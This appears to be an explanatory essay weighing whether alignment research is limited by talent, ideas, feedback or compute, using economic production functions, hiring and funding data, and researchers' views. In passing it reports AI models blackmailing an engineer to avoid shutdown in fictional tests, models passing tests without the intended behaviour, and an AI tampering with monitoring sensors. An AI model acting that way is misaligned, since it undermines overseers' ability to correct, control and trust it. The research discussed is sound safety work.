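# Is alignment research constrained by talent, ideas, feedback loops or compute?

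## How economists tell which input holds research back

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as people intend, and on checking whether they do. It includes designing training methods, building tests that provoke bad behaviour, studying a model's internal workings, and devising ways for people to supervise systems that may know more than they do. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Both use many of the same skills and machines.

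People who fund and do alignment research disagree about what holds it back. Some think the field has too few experienced researchers. Others think it has too few good ideas, or that it lacks reliable feedback loops, in which researchers try something, learn whether it worked and correct it. Still others say it lacks compute (computing power) and access to the most advanced models. A foundation with ten million dollars has to decide whether to spend it on training newcomers, computing time or better tests. The answer also affects how much AI systems can speed up the work, since they can supply some of these inputs easily and others hardly at all.

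### One project from question to result

A project at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, used all four. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 did this and what would stop it. They considered three explanations. The training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The behaviour might have carried over from training on other skills. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about rogue machines. They came to favour the third explanation, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat,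 while the dilemmas had the model act as an agent with tools.

The team first trained the model on dilemmas much like those in the test. About 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to misbehave lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but transcripts in which it also gave its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. The team then tried "difficult advice" conversations, in which a user has the ethical problem and the model gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations did as well on the test as one trained on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test.

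A model can learn to pass a test without learning the behaviour it is meant to measure, so the team also ran automated audits covering situations far from the training material. Training on near-copies of the test brought no improvement in these audits, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour.

The labour came from eleven authors, who count quick iteration through many versions of the training data among the most important elements of the work. Claude also did some of the labour by drafting and then rewriting the conversations; without the final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%. The idea was to have the model give advice. The feedback came from three staged dilemmas and the audits. The compute was used to retrain Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 many times, which the team could do because it worked at the company that owns them.

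The project needed all of these inputs, but that does not show which was scarce. To find that out, one would have to know how much further the team would have got with, say, two more researchers or twice the computing budget.

### Binding constraints

Economists define an input's marginal product as the extra output from one more unit of that input, with the other inputs unchanged. If Y is research output, X the amount of some input and p its price, then (∂Y/∂X)/p is the extra output per extra dollar spent on that input. The binding constraint is the input with the highest value of (∂Y/∂X)/p.

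More researchers and more computing usually both help research somewhat, so the claim that talent is the bottleneck means only that an extra dollar helps more when spent on talent than on other inputs. Research is seldom held back by a bottleneck in the stricter everyday sense, as on an assembly line where every part passes through every machine and speeding up any but the slowest achieves nothing. A funder who knew the return on each input would move money towards the highest until the returns evened out. So anyone who claims a large gap needs to explain what keeps money from closing it, such as the years it takes to train a researcher or a company's refusal to share its models.

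Economists can't observe marginal products directly, so development economists have looked for other ways to find a binding constraint. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advise governments to choose the reform with the largest direct effect on growth instead of trying to fix everything that is wrong. They compare Brazil and El Salvador, which both had low savings and workforces among the least schooled in Latin America. A list of what each country lacked would have looked much the same. But the returns to schooling were just about the highest in the region in Brazil and below the regional average in El Salvador. Savings were also in greater demand in Brazil, where the overnight interest rate, after inflation, was above 30% in 1998, whereas El Salvador's banks had more money than domestic borrowers wanted and were lending to firms in neighbouring countries.

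El Salvador also had something close to an experiment when money sent home by emigrants rose steeply, giving the country more to invest. Investment did not rise, and domestic saving fell by almost as much as the money from emigrants had risen.

Saying "we lack X" does not show that X is the binding constraint. Better evidence is how much people will pay for a little more of X, or what happens when more of it arrives. Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* applies this point to education. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010 without, on average, making countries richer. In some places the schools taught little. One comparison covered ten countries, and in six of them at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. Elsewhere, people may have had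 the skills but lacked the other inputs needed to use them. Similarly, more people may have taken a course in alignment than can do the research.

The binding constraint can also change. Modest reforms gave the Dominican Republic more than a decade of fast growth, which ended in a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues take the crisis as a sign that other constraints, such as weak institutions, tighten as an economy grows. Likewise, a diagnosis of alignment research that was correct in 2022 could be wrong by 2026.

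### How new ideas depend on effort and on old ideas

A research production function is a formula that relates research inputs to the progress they yield. One that economists often start from goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Charles Jones was revising models in which a larger number of researchers makes the economy grow permanently faster, a prediction at odds with the record of industrialised countries. In the notation of Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, with R for research effort, the revised formula is

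new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas that already exist, and ν is a constant that sets the general productivity of research.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when research effort rises by one percent and the stock of ideas stays the same. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. But researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, so λ is probably below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers yields only 1.41 times as many new ideas, and it takes four times as many researchers to double the flow. This penalty for working in parallel matters a great deal when the extra researchers are copies of one AI system, since they may all think of the same experiment.

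The exponent φ (phi) is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when the existing stock is one percent larger. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. A negative φ means that new ideas become harder to find because researchers found the easy ones first. If φ is positive but below 1, growth can still slow. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the stock quadruples. The same number of researchers then produces twice as many new ideas a year, but relative to a stock four times as large, that is half the former growth rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so that steady progress there has required ever more research effort.

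When φ is below 1, a single permanent increase in the share of people who do research raises the growth rate only temporarily, but leaves the stock of ideas higher than it would have been. Hiring a cohort of researchers, or equipping them once with a better tool, has the same kind of effect.

### When one input can stand in for another

Research effort in this formula is a single quantity. To ask whether people or compute are scarce, one has to take it apart, and the usual tool is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. For labour L and compute C with equal weights it reads

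R = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. When σ is very large, either input can replace the other.

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and compute, which gives an output of 1. Its labour then grows tenfold, perhaps because AI agents take over much of the work, while its compute stays fixed.

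| σ | Output after labour grows tenfold | Output with unlimited labour | Value of a little more compute, relative to a little more labour, after the tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 100 times |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit | 3.2 times |

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in labour yields most of the possible gain, and even an infinite supply of researchers could at most double the original output. At σ = 2, the laboratory keeps gaining from each further increase in labour.

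Before the increase, an extra unit of labour and an extra unit of compute were worth the same. Afterwards, as the last column shows, compute is worth more in every row, but whether it is the binding constraint depends on its price. At σ = 2, labour remains the better purchase if a unit of compute costs more than 3.2 times as much as a unit of labour. At σ = 0.5, compute would have to cost more than 100 times as much. People who agree about headcounts and budgets can therefore still disagree about what to fund because they hold different beliefs about σ. Economists have begun to estimate σ for AI laboratories.

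### Weak links

Real research has many more than two inputs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) use a "weak link" production function, which treats production as a long series of complementary tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. They build on economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors where productivity rises fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services, where it rises slowly, take up more. Growth then depends less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

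The same chapter applies the argument to research. Machines took over typing, library searches and much data analysis, and researchers do the remaining tasks. As machines become more plentiful, adding more of them stops helping, and the flow of ideas comes to depend on the scarcest input, the researchers. The size of the gain depends on how many tasks remain and who can do them. If σ = 0.5 in the formula and machines do half of all tasks at unlimited speed, research output quadruples when the researchers this frees can move to the other half. If they cannot move because the remaining tasks require a skill or permission that few people have, output only doubles. With nine tenths of the tasks automated, output rises a hundredfold if people can move and tenfold if they cannot.

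The weak-link argument allows for very large gains, though most come late. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do almost instantly, while people still choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. On this account, growth speeds up markedly only after automation has reached the vast majority of the weak links. If machines could do every research task, the limit would disappear, and growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues would become explosive.

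Everything here assumes that σ is below 1, which the chapter argues for but does not measure. If σ were above 1, researchers would not be a necessary input, and accumulating machines would have been enough to make growth explode without any further automation. Growth has not exploded, which is a fair reason to doubt that σ is high for the economy as a whole over the long run, but it is weaker evidence about one young research field over five years.

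For alignment, the four rival answers are opinions about which link in the chain of tasks is weak. Feedback fits this model better than it fits the two-input formula, which has no variable for it. Checking whether a method worked is one of the tasks in the chain, and if it stays slow, it limits the gains from faster coding and more experiments.

### Alignment research has no unit of output

To estimate any of these formulas, an economist needs a measure of output, and capabilities research has several. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. By one version of this measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

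Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared a production function for AI research with decades of data. They counted papers and patents and built a benchmark index from 8,858 combinations of a machine-learning task and a dataset. They inferred from payroll's share of spending at American research organisations that one percent more computing capital raises output by about 0.2 percent, and one percent more labour raises it by about 0.8 percent. These estimates fit the data, in which computing resources doubled about every two years and papers and patents about every ten. The benchmark measures doubled every two and a half to three years, so the measured speed of progress depends on which measure an economist picks, even in a field with plenty of them. The study assumes a formula in which σ equals 1, so it cannot show whether compute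 or labour would become a hard limit if the other grew very fast.

Alignment research has no comparable measure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that mainstream AI research measures success by how well a system performs a task, while safety research aims to ensure that certain harms never occur. A disaster that doesn't happen can't be counted, and it might not have happened even without the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI can't be measured directly, so researchers must use measurable proxies, such as test scores.

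The Anthropic project shows how far a proxy can mislead. On the staged dilemmas, enough training on near-copies of the test did as well as training on difficult advice. An economist who measured output by that score would have credited both methods with the same progress, but training on near-copies brought no improvement in the audits, which are also a proxy.

For this reason nobody has estimated a production function for alignment research, and the evidence on what constrains it is indirect. Surveys show what organisations say they are short of, and hiring records show what they will pay for, much as interest rates did for Brazil. Prices are a poorer guide here, though, because a laboratory that bids for a researcher may want them for capabilities work. Experiments are closer to the case of the emigrants' money in El Salvador. Someone supplies much more of one input, such as AI agents that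 run experiments, and sees whether results improve. This works only where results can be scored, so it favours the parts of alignment that are easiest to measure.

The remaining estimates are for AI research in general, and they apply to alignment only if the two kinds of work combine people and compute in similar ways. They also have large gaps. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one of the biggest unknowns is how AI companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models that help with the research.

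## The view that experienced researchers are the scarcest input

Anthropic has money, computing power and its own advanced models, yet members of its alignment team say they are short of people. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment and that the team has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They added that time spent on well-defined problems takes researchers away from the vaguer and riskier ones that most need human judgement. They therefore built AI agents that run alignment experiments for about $22 an hour. They also say that the bottleneck is already moving towards designing tests.

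People should be scarcest at a company that has plenty of everything else, so Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence about a university group or a small nonprofit. But the view has wider support. The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on AI and other catastrophic risks. Attendees of the 2026 summit wrote memos for one another, and the organisers' summary lists, among the points of broad agreement, that talent and not funding is the binding constraint on AI safety. (AI safety is a wider field than alignment and includes policy and security.)

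The organisers inferred that agreement from the memos. They also surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published, but the organisers didn't ask what the field was short of. They had also chosen whom to invite, and one critic guessed that the circle they drew from accounts for about 30% of the thinking on the subject.

The survey question that came closest to testing this view let attendees pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that should get significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth. Someone who thinks that technical research has run out of good people to hire might well vote this way, since more money would achieve little. Someone who thinks that research matters less than politics might also do so, and the most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China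 and the United States.

One respondent wrote that the field should work harder to attract experienced people who can found and lead organisations, and that most existing fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. Those who call talent the constraint mostly mean a shortage of such experienced people, because newcomers are plentiful.

### The size of the field and the number of newcomers

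There seems to be no full count of alignment researchers for 2026. A September 2025 count found about 620 full-time technical staff at 68 AI safety organisations, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. Its figures for the leading companies were low: 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. In March 2026, Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of that column, gives Olson's count as about 373 people at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000.

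Olson's total includes roughly 200 people at OpenAI, more than ten times the earlier figure. Hiring alone can hardly explain the gap, so the two counts must define safety work differently. Using Olson's company figures in the 2025 count would raise its total to about 900. If the original 620 instead grew at the field's long-run rate of 21% a year, there would be about 750 people by autumn 2026. A reasonable guess is 700 to 1,000 people, plus an unknown number of university researchers who work on the same problems without calling their work AI safety.

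Far more people are trying to enter the field than work in it. Newcomers usually start with a research fellowship, spending a few months on a project under a mentor. A review of the hiring evidence in May 2026 found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, one such programme, puts its own rate at about 3% and those of similar programmes between 1% and 5%. Even so, the review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026, at least twice the number of people the field employs.

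A field of 900 people that grows by 21% a year adds about 190 jobs a year, which is fewer than one for every ten fellows. Some fellows attend two programmes and are counted twice in the total, and others go on to doctorates, policy work or companies outside these counts. The best-known programme, MATS, is a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with established researchers, and its reported results are much better than this ratio. It reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. But those cohorts were highly selected, and they entered the job market before the number of fellows grew so large.

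### How a lack of mentors leaves able newcomers unused

The May 2026 review concludes that technical research has plenty of young researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Much of the evidence comes from MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Their answers suggest how employers in a field can turn away able people while reporting a shortage of talent.

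A new researcher can often write code and run experiments but still needs someone to help choose the question, notice a flawed comparison and say when to give up. An experienced researcher can do this for only a few people before the supervision gets worse. So an organisation that can pay ten recruits but supervise only two will hire two.

Because a poor hire wastes scarce supervision time, employers look for people who need almost no guidance. They doubt that interviews and publications show independence, so they rely on having worked with the candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. They turn down gifted newcomers who have neither kind of backing, and those newcomers never get the experience that would have provided it, which leaves the field with fewer supervisors a few years later.

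A simple formula shows which quantities matter. Let S be the number of experienced researchers, k the number of newcomers each can supervise at once, T the years it takes a newcomer to become experienced, and r the share who stay and get that far. Then

new experienced researchers per year = S × k × r / T

Suppose S is 100, k is 2, r is one half and T is four years. These numbers are illustrative, although a k of 2 matches MATS's *Program Talent Manager* job advertisement, which mentions cohorts of more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors. The field then gains 25 experienced researchers a year. Doubling the number of applicants would not change this, because the formula does not include applicants. If each supervisor could handle three newcomers equally well, the field would gain 37.5 a year.

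In terms of the CES function, experienced and inexperienced researchers are poor substitutes, with σ well below 1. Another newcomer adds little, while another supervisor adds their own work and that of the people they can take on. The time T also explains why money doesn't quickly fix the shortage of experienced researchers.

Organisations can raise k to some extent by hiring research managers, who keep projects on course and help newcomers plan. These managers need not be outstanding researchers, though the review found that they too are hard to hire. Supervision is not the limit everywhere. MATS found that some large, established organisations had people free to supervise but could not recruit because of internal headcount rules.

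AI tools may make the shortage worse. The people MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than junior engineers, who tend to accept poor code that someone must later rewrite. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. If agents take over the tasks newcomers learn from, companies will need fewer newcomers and may eventually have fewer experienced people.

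### Why experience is slow to build and costly to import

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that researchers take so long to train because, as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their noted work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. They began producing major ideas later and did not make up for it by staying productive for longer.

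This applies only partly to alignment. Most research on aligning large language models is only a few years old, so a newcomer has far less to read than a new physicist does. If reading were the main obstacle, T would be short and the shortage would soon end on its own. But employers seem to want skills that people learn by doing. Some told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

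Alignment research could also recruit experienced people from other fields. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how much it costs to get scientists to change topics. He looked at who applied for US National Institutes of Health grants set aside for particular topics, and compared those topics with the scientists' previous work. Scientists strongly preferred topics close to their own, and getting one to move even a short distance took a substantial amount of extra funding. But the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than repaid the extra cost.

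Moving into alignment may be easier than changing topics in biomedicine. Someone who trains language models to write better code can use the same skills and software to study why models deceive people. Pay is more likely to be the obstacle. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading AI researchers had far outgrown supply, and that Google DeepMind was reportedly using agreements to keep some of them from joining a rival for six to twelve months. Nonprofits have to compete for these researchers with companies that want them for capabilities research.

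The dispute over whether talent or funding is scarcer is partly one of definition. An organisation that cannot find a suitable researcher at the salary it offers may say it lacks talent, while a richer one would offer more. The higher salary increases the number of alignment researchers if it attracts someone from capabilities work, but not if it attracts someone from another alignment team.

### The rival claim that money is the constraint

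In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth reported that the field's main problem had changed within a month or two. Grantmakers had said for years that they had more money than good projects to spend it on, but several had now told him the opposite was true. A recent round called Lightspeed Grants had received far more promising applications than it could pay for, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, was also short of money. Wentworth concluded that grants for recruiting and training newcomers now made much less sense.

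People who replied attributed the change to the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose owners had given generously to the field. The promise of that money had drawn people in, and many of them were still there when it disappeared. The shortage of money was real, but the number of good projects had not changed much in a month or two, so which input limits the field can depend on a single donor's finances.

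Other replies said that the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had money but too few staff to distribute it. In 2022 it made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. A small grant takes roughly as much work to assess as a large one, so a funder short of staff will favour established organisations, and an independent researcher who needs $10,000 may go without. The head of one such organisation, FAR, wrote that it could use more money but would still rather a strong researcher joined than donated, though the difference in value between the two was narrowing.

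By 2026 there was more money for AI safety, but still too few people to assess applications. Worldwide, between 30 and 60 people decide on AI safety grants, and together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic total. Its technical safety team tripled in a year, and another funder, Longview Philanthropy, went from four grantmakers to ten, yet grantmakers still say they pass up promising projects for lack of time. Good grantmakers need to know the field well, so hiring one can mean taking an experienced person away from research. The shortage of experienced people therefore looks to applicants like a shortage of money.

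One response is for donors to share evaluators. Lightcone Commons, a platform that has completed its first round of grants, lets donors rely on evaluators with a good record and split the cost of a project with others. If grantmakers' limited time is delaying funding, this should help even if no donor gives more.

Much more money may be coming. In September, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted that Anthropic had done so by late November. Many of the likely donors work at AI companies or have invested in them, and Chen asks what would happen to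 safety funding if those companies lost 80% of their value; it could fall back to where it was in 2023.

### Vacancies, pay and output

If experienced researchers are the scarcest input, funded senior posts should stay empty while junior posts fill at once. Part of this pattern is visible. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, discusses why the field is so hard to enter although many organisations are hiring. Job seekers and employers interviewed in 2026 described posts that stayed open for months despite hundreds of applications, including 670 for one role.

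Another explanation from the same interviews is that organisations hire badly. One experienced professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One employer regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified, and several employers admitted that they struggled to judge experience from outside the field. However, another employer gave trial work to people with impressive records and found them surprisingly weak. Most of these cases concern operations and management, so they are only indirect evidence about hiring senior alignment researchers. A count of funded research vacancies by seniority, with the time each took to fill, would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published one.

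If experienced alignment researchers are the scarcest input, their salaries should also rise faster than those of newcomers, and employers should be willing to give up a good deal of computing to get one more of them. The high pay of leading AI researchers is weak evidence of this, since most of it is for capabilities work. The cost of supporting newcomers is easier to estimate. MATS gives each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, which comes to about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals and travel. At that price a funder could support many more fellows, which fits the claim that newcomers are not the scarce input, though a newcomer's computing costs more than their time.

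If experienced researchers are the scarcest input, a team that gains one should produce much more than a team that gains a newcomer, and a team that loses one should produce noticeably less. Measuring these changes would give the most direct evidence, but nobody has done so for alignment. The number of technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Without a unit of output, nobody can tell whether progress doubled too, and some researchers deny that progress scales with the number of people.

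Two large changes now under way could help test these explanations. First, thousands of fellows are entering the field. If people in general were scarce, organisations would be hiring them quickly, and the evidence so far is that they are not. That counts against a general talent shortage, but it is consistent with a shortage of senior people and with explanations that blame headcount rules, slow hiring and too few grantmakers. Second, the money from Anthropic's listing, like the money that emigrants sent to El Salvador, offers a test of whether funding is the constraint. If grants grow several times over and the amount of good research hardly changes, funding was not the constraint. If small groups start hiring experienced people away from capabilities work, then much of what they called a talent shortage was a lack of money.

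Neither change would show why experienced people are valuable. In its report on the interviews, MATS suggests that research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, is perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes on more of the routine experiments. If employers are looking for these abilities, the shortage they describe is largely a shortage of people with good ideas.

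## The view that good ideas are the scarcest input

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied alignment long before large language models existed, doubts that adding people with good ideas would bring a solution much closer. In 2023 he wrote that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. But each newcomer who could open up a promising direction seemed to open a different one. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the theorist Paul Christiano did not benefit from each other's research, and John Wentworth's arrival sped up neither of them. Soares guessed that assistants and good operations staff might make a researcher who can open up new directions about twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to lead it in the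 same direction, and none had worked.

He argues that the range of possible approaches is enormous and that most people need an intuition to guide them through it. Few people have an intuition that might lead to a solution, and those few rarely share the same one. In his simplest illustration, every such intuition would lead to a solution, but only after 30 years of study, so a hundred people each pursuing their own would take as long as one person.

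Real paths differ in length, and Soares accepts that more people would shorten the wait a little. Suppose each path takes between 20 and 60 years, with every length equally likely, and the field finishes when the first researcher does. One researcher then takes 40 years on average, four take 28 and nine take 24. Going from one researcher to four cuts the average wait by 30%, whereas it would fall by 75% if their work stacked perfectly.

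The case for recruiting more visionaries is stronger if most research directions fail. If each direction has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, ten researchers have a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and fifty have a 92% chance. These figures hold only if each researcher pursues a different direction, which copies of one AI system may not do.

### Work that more people cannot shorten

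In another of Soares's models, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in 180 pieces of five years each, which different people can do at the same time. The other 100 come in four serial chunks of 25 years each. The steps within a chunk must follow one another, so a second person cannot shorten it.

| Workforce | Years until everything is done |
|---|---|
| 20 people | 50 |
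| 40 people | 25 |
| 184 people | 25 |
| 1,840 people | 25 |
| 40 AI researchers, each thinking 10 times as fast as a person | 2.5 |
| 184 AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast | 0.25 |

With 184 people, 180 finish after five years and can't help the other four, who need another 20 years. In general, N people need at least 1,000/N years or 25 years, whichever is longer. An AI that thinks k times as fast divides both figures by k, so the minimum falls to 25/k years, whereas hiring more people can't reduce it below 25.

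This assumes that the AI can do the serial work at all, and that the work is slow because thinking takes time. Soares believes that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, and that it can take a new generation, trained in the old methods but not attached to them, to find better ones. If that is the cause of the delay, an AI that thinks quickly with the old concepts will make little progress. A company can train a new model in much less than a generation, but the model will have learned from the same papers.

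Soares devised the model to answer people who defend capabilities research by saying it also advances alignment. If advanced AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves 24, too few to finish the serial chunks. That would be a disaster even if the same research completed all 900 years of divisible work.

The numbers are invented, and the model is persuasive only if alignment requires a lot of serial work, which nobody seems to have estimated. Soares thinks that observing how current models behave is easy to divide among many people, while work that needs a theory of minds is mostly serial. Anthropic's study of blackmail in fictional dilemmas was mostly divisible, since a bigger team could have tried more versions of the training data at once. Someone who expects studies like that to be enough has little reason to worry about the 25 years.

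### Why researchers may avoid the hardest problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay, Wentworth tries to explain why most researchers don't work on the few deep problems that, on this view, hold back the field. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of support, perhaps from MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly recognises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets a small but tangible result, so he carries on and funders keep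 paying him. Because it is easy to see that Bob has a result but very hard to measure whether it makes anyone safer, the field fills up over time with people like him.

A third newcomer, Carol, turns away from the hard problem without noticing. She realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which in extreme cases would make its misbehaviour undetectable. She briefly wonders whether people could manage without trustworthy sensors, but she sees nowhere to start, so she returns to an easier version of the problem and later finds reasons for doing so. Wentworth thinks companies choose between whole theories of alignment in a similar way. An executive who wants to build advanced AI first will favour the expert whose views seem to permit it.

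The story of Alice and Bob predicts that researchers will drift towards easy problems whether or not those are the important ones. Wentworth concedes that they might be, but assumes they are not and links to the arguments elsewhere. The essay therefore explains how a field could neglect its most important problems without showing that alignment research has done so. Short fellowships make the mechanism plausible, because three months is long enough to produce a small result but seldom long enough to make headway on a deep problem. The mechanism also makes a prediction that could be tested, which is that fellows who start on hard problems should leave research more often than equally able fellows who start on easy ones.

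Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the present field. In his experience, such people can see ways to approach the hard problems that typical science undergraduates cannot. If so, much of the money spent on training newcomers goes to the wrong people. His evidence is his personal impressions, including of people who attend a conference on alignment theory. Suitable recruits may be easier to find now than in 2024, because many mathematicians fear that AI will take over their work and are looking for something else to do, though AI companies are already hiring some of the best of them.

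### Whether ideas become harder to find

Economists have measured how the research effort needed to produce new ideas changes as a field ages. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The pace of progress has stayed constant at 35% a year, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, so each researcher now contributes less than one eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The study also found that research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years, according to a summary in *Infinite Growth* (2022).

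These figures can be put into the formula for new ideas, ν × R^λ × A^φ. Chip density grows at a constant rate when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of density. The 18-fold rise in research effort over about 45 years is roughly 6.4% a year. If λ is 1, then 1 − φ is about 0.18 and φ is about 0.8. Earlier discoveries therefore helped later chip researchers, who each added more to density in absolute terms than their predecessors had, but not enough to keep percentage growth steady without more people.

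Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this study alongside others and describes the same need for increasing effort in varied fields. But alignment research probably hasn't reached that stage. Economists can study chips because engineers have recorded their density for decades, and a technology that old has had time to use up its easy improvements. Research on aligning language models is much younger, and simple ideas still bring large gains, as training on "difficult advice" conversations did at Anthropic.

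If Wentworth is right, though, the field is solving its easy problems first, and its productivity could fall sharply when it reaches the harder ones it has put off. The chip figures can't settle this, because they show how much harder it gets to continue along a known path, and Soares and Wentworth think alignment researchers have yet to find one.

### Plenty of directions, and perhaps no missing idea

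Anthropic's alignment team reports the opposite problem, a backlog of promising directions and too few people to pursue them. Such a team gains little from another idea of the usual quality, so ideas are not its binding constraint. But an idea much better than the rest would take priority, and even a long backlog may not include one. Wentworth could also reply that a company's backlog consists mostly of problems its staff expect to make progress on.

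Other critics doubt that alignment is missing one deep idea. Some point out that deep learning has advanced for two decades mainly by trial and error, with little help from theory. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that ordinary methods are also holding up for alignment. Soares and others had feared that a model's abilities would extend to new situations while its good behaviour did not. Yet Claude has become a superhuman mathematician that, according to Snider, people can leave working unsupervised for weeks. Snider infers that such a system might do the remaining safety research by patient effort, for instance by working through the billions of features (patterns that a network has learned to represent) inside a model. But a model has had little to gain from behaving badly while proving theorems, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave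 if it had more to gain.

A commenter who replied to Snider suspects that there is no deep idea to find. On this view, the only alignment that exists is weak and will fail the first time a superintelligent system has a strong reason to break it. A better idea would not help, so the commenter favours a pause in AI development. Snider also rejects the search for one deep idea, but Snider's view supports spending on large-scale empirical work. The commenter's view implies that alignment research of any kind can achieve little.

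### AI as a source of mathematical ideas

If ideas are scarce because few people have the right intuitions, AI might supply some. The best evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open for nearly 170 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. One week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

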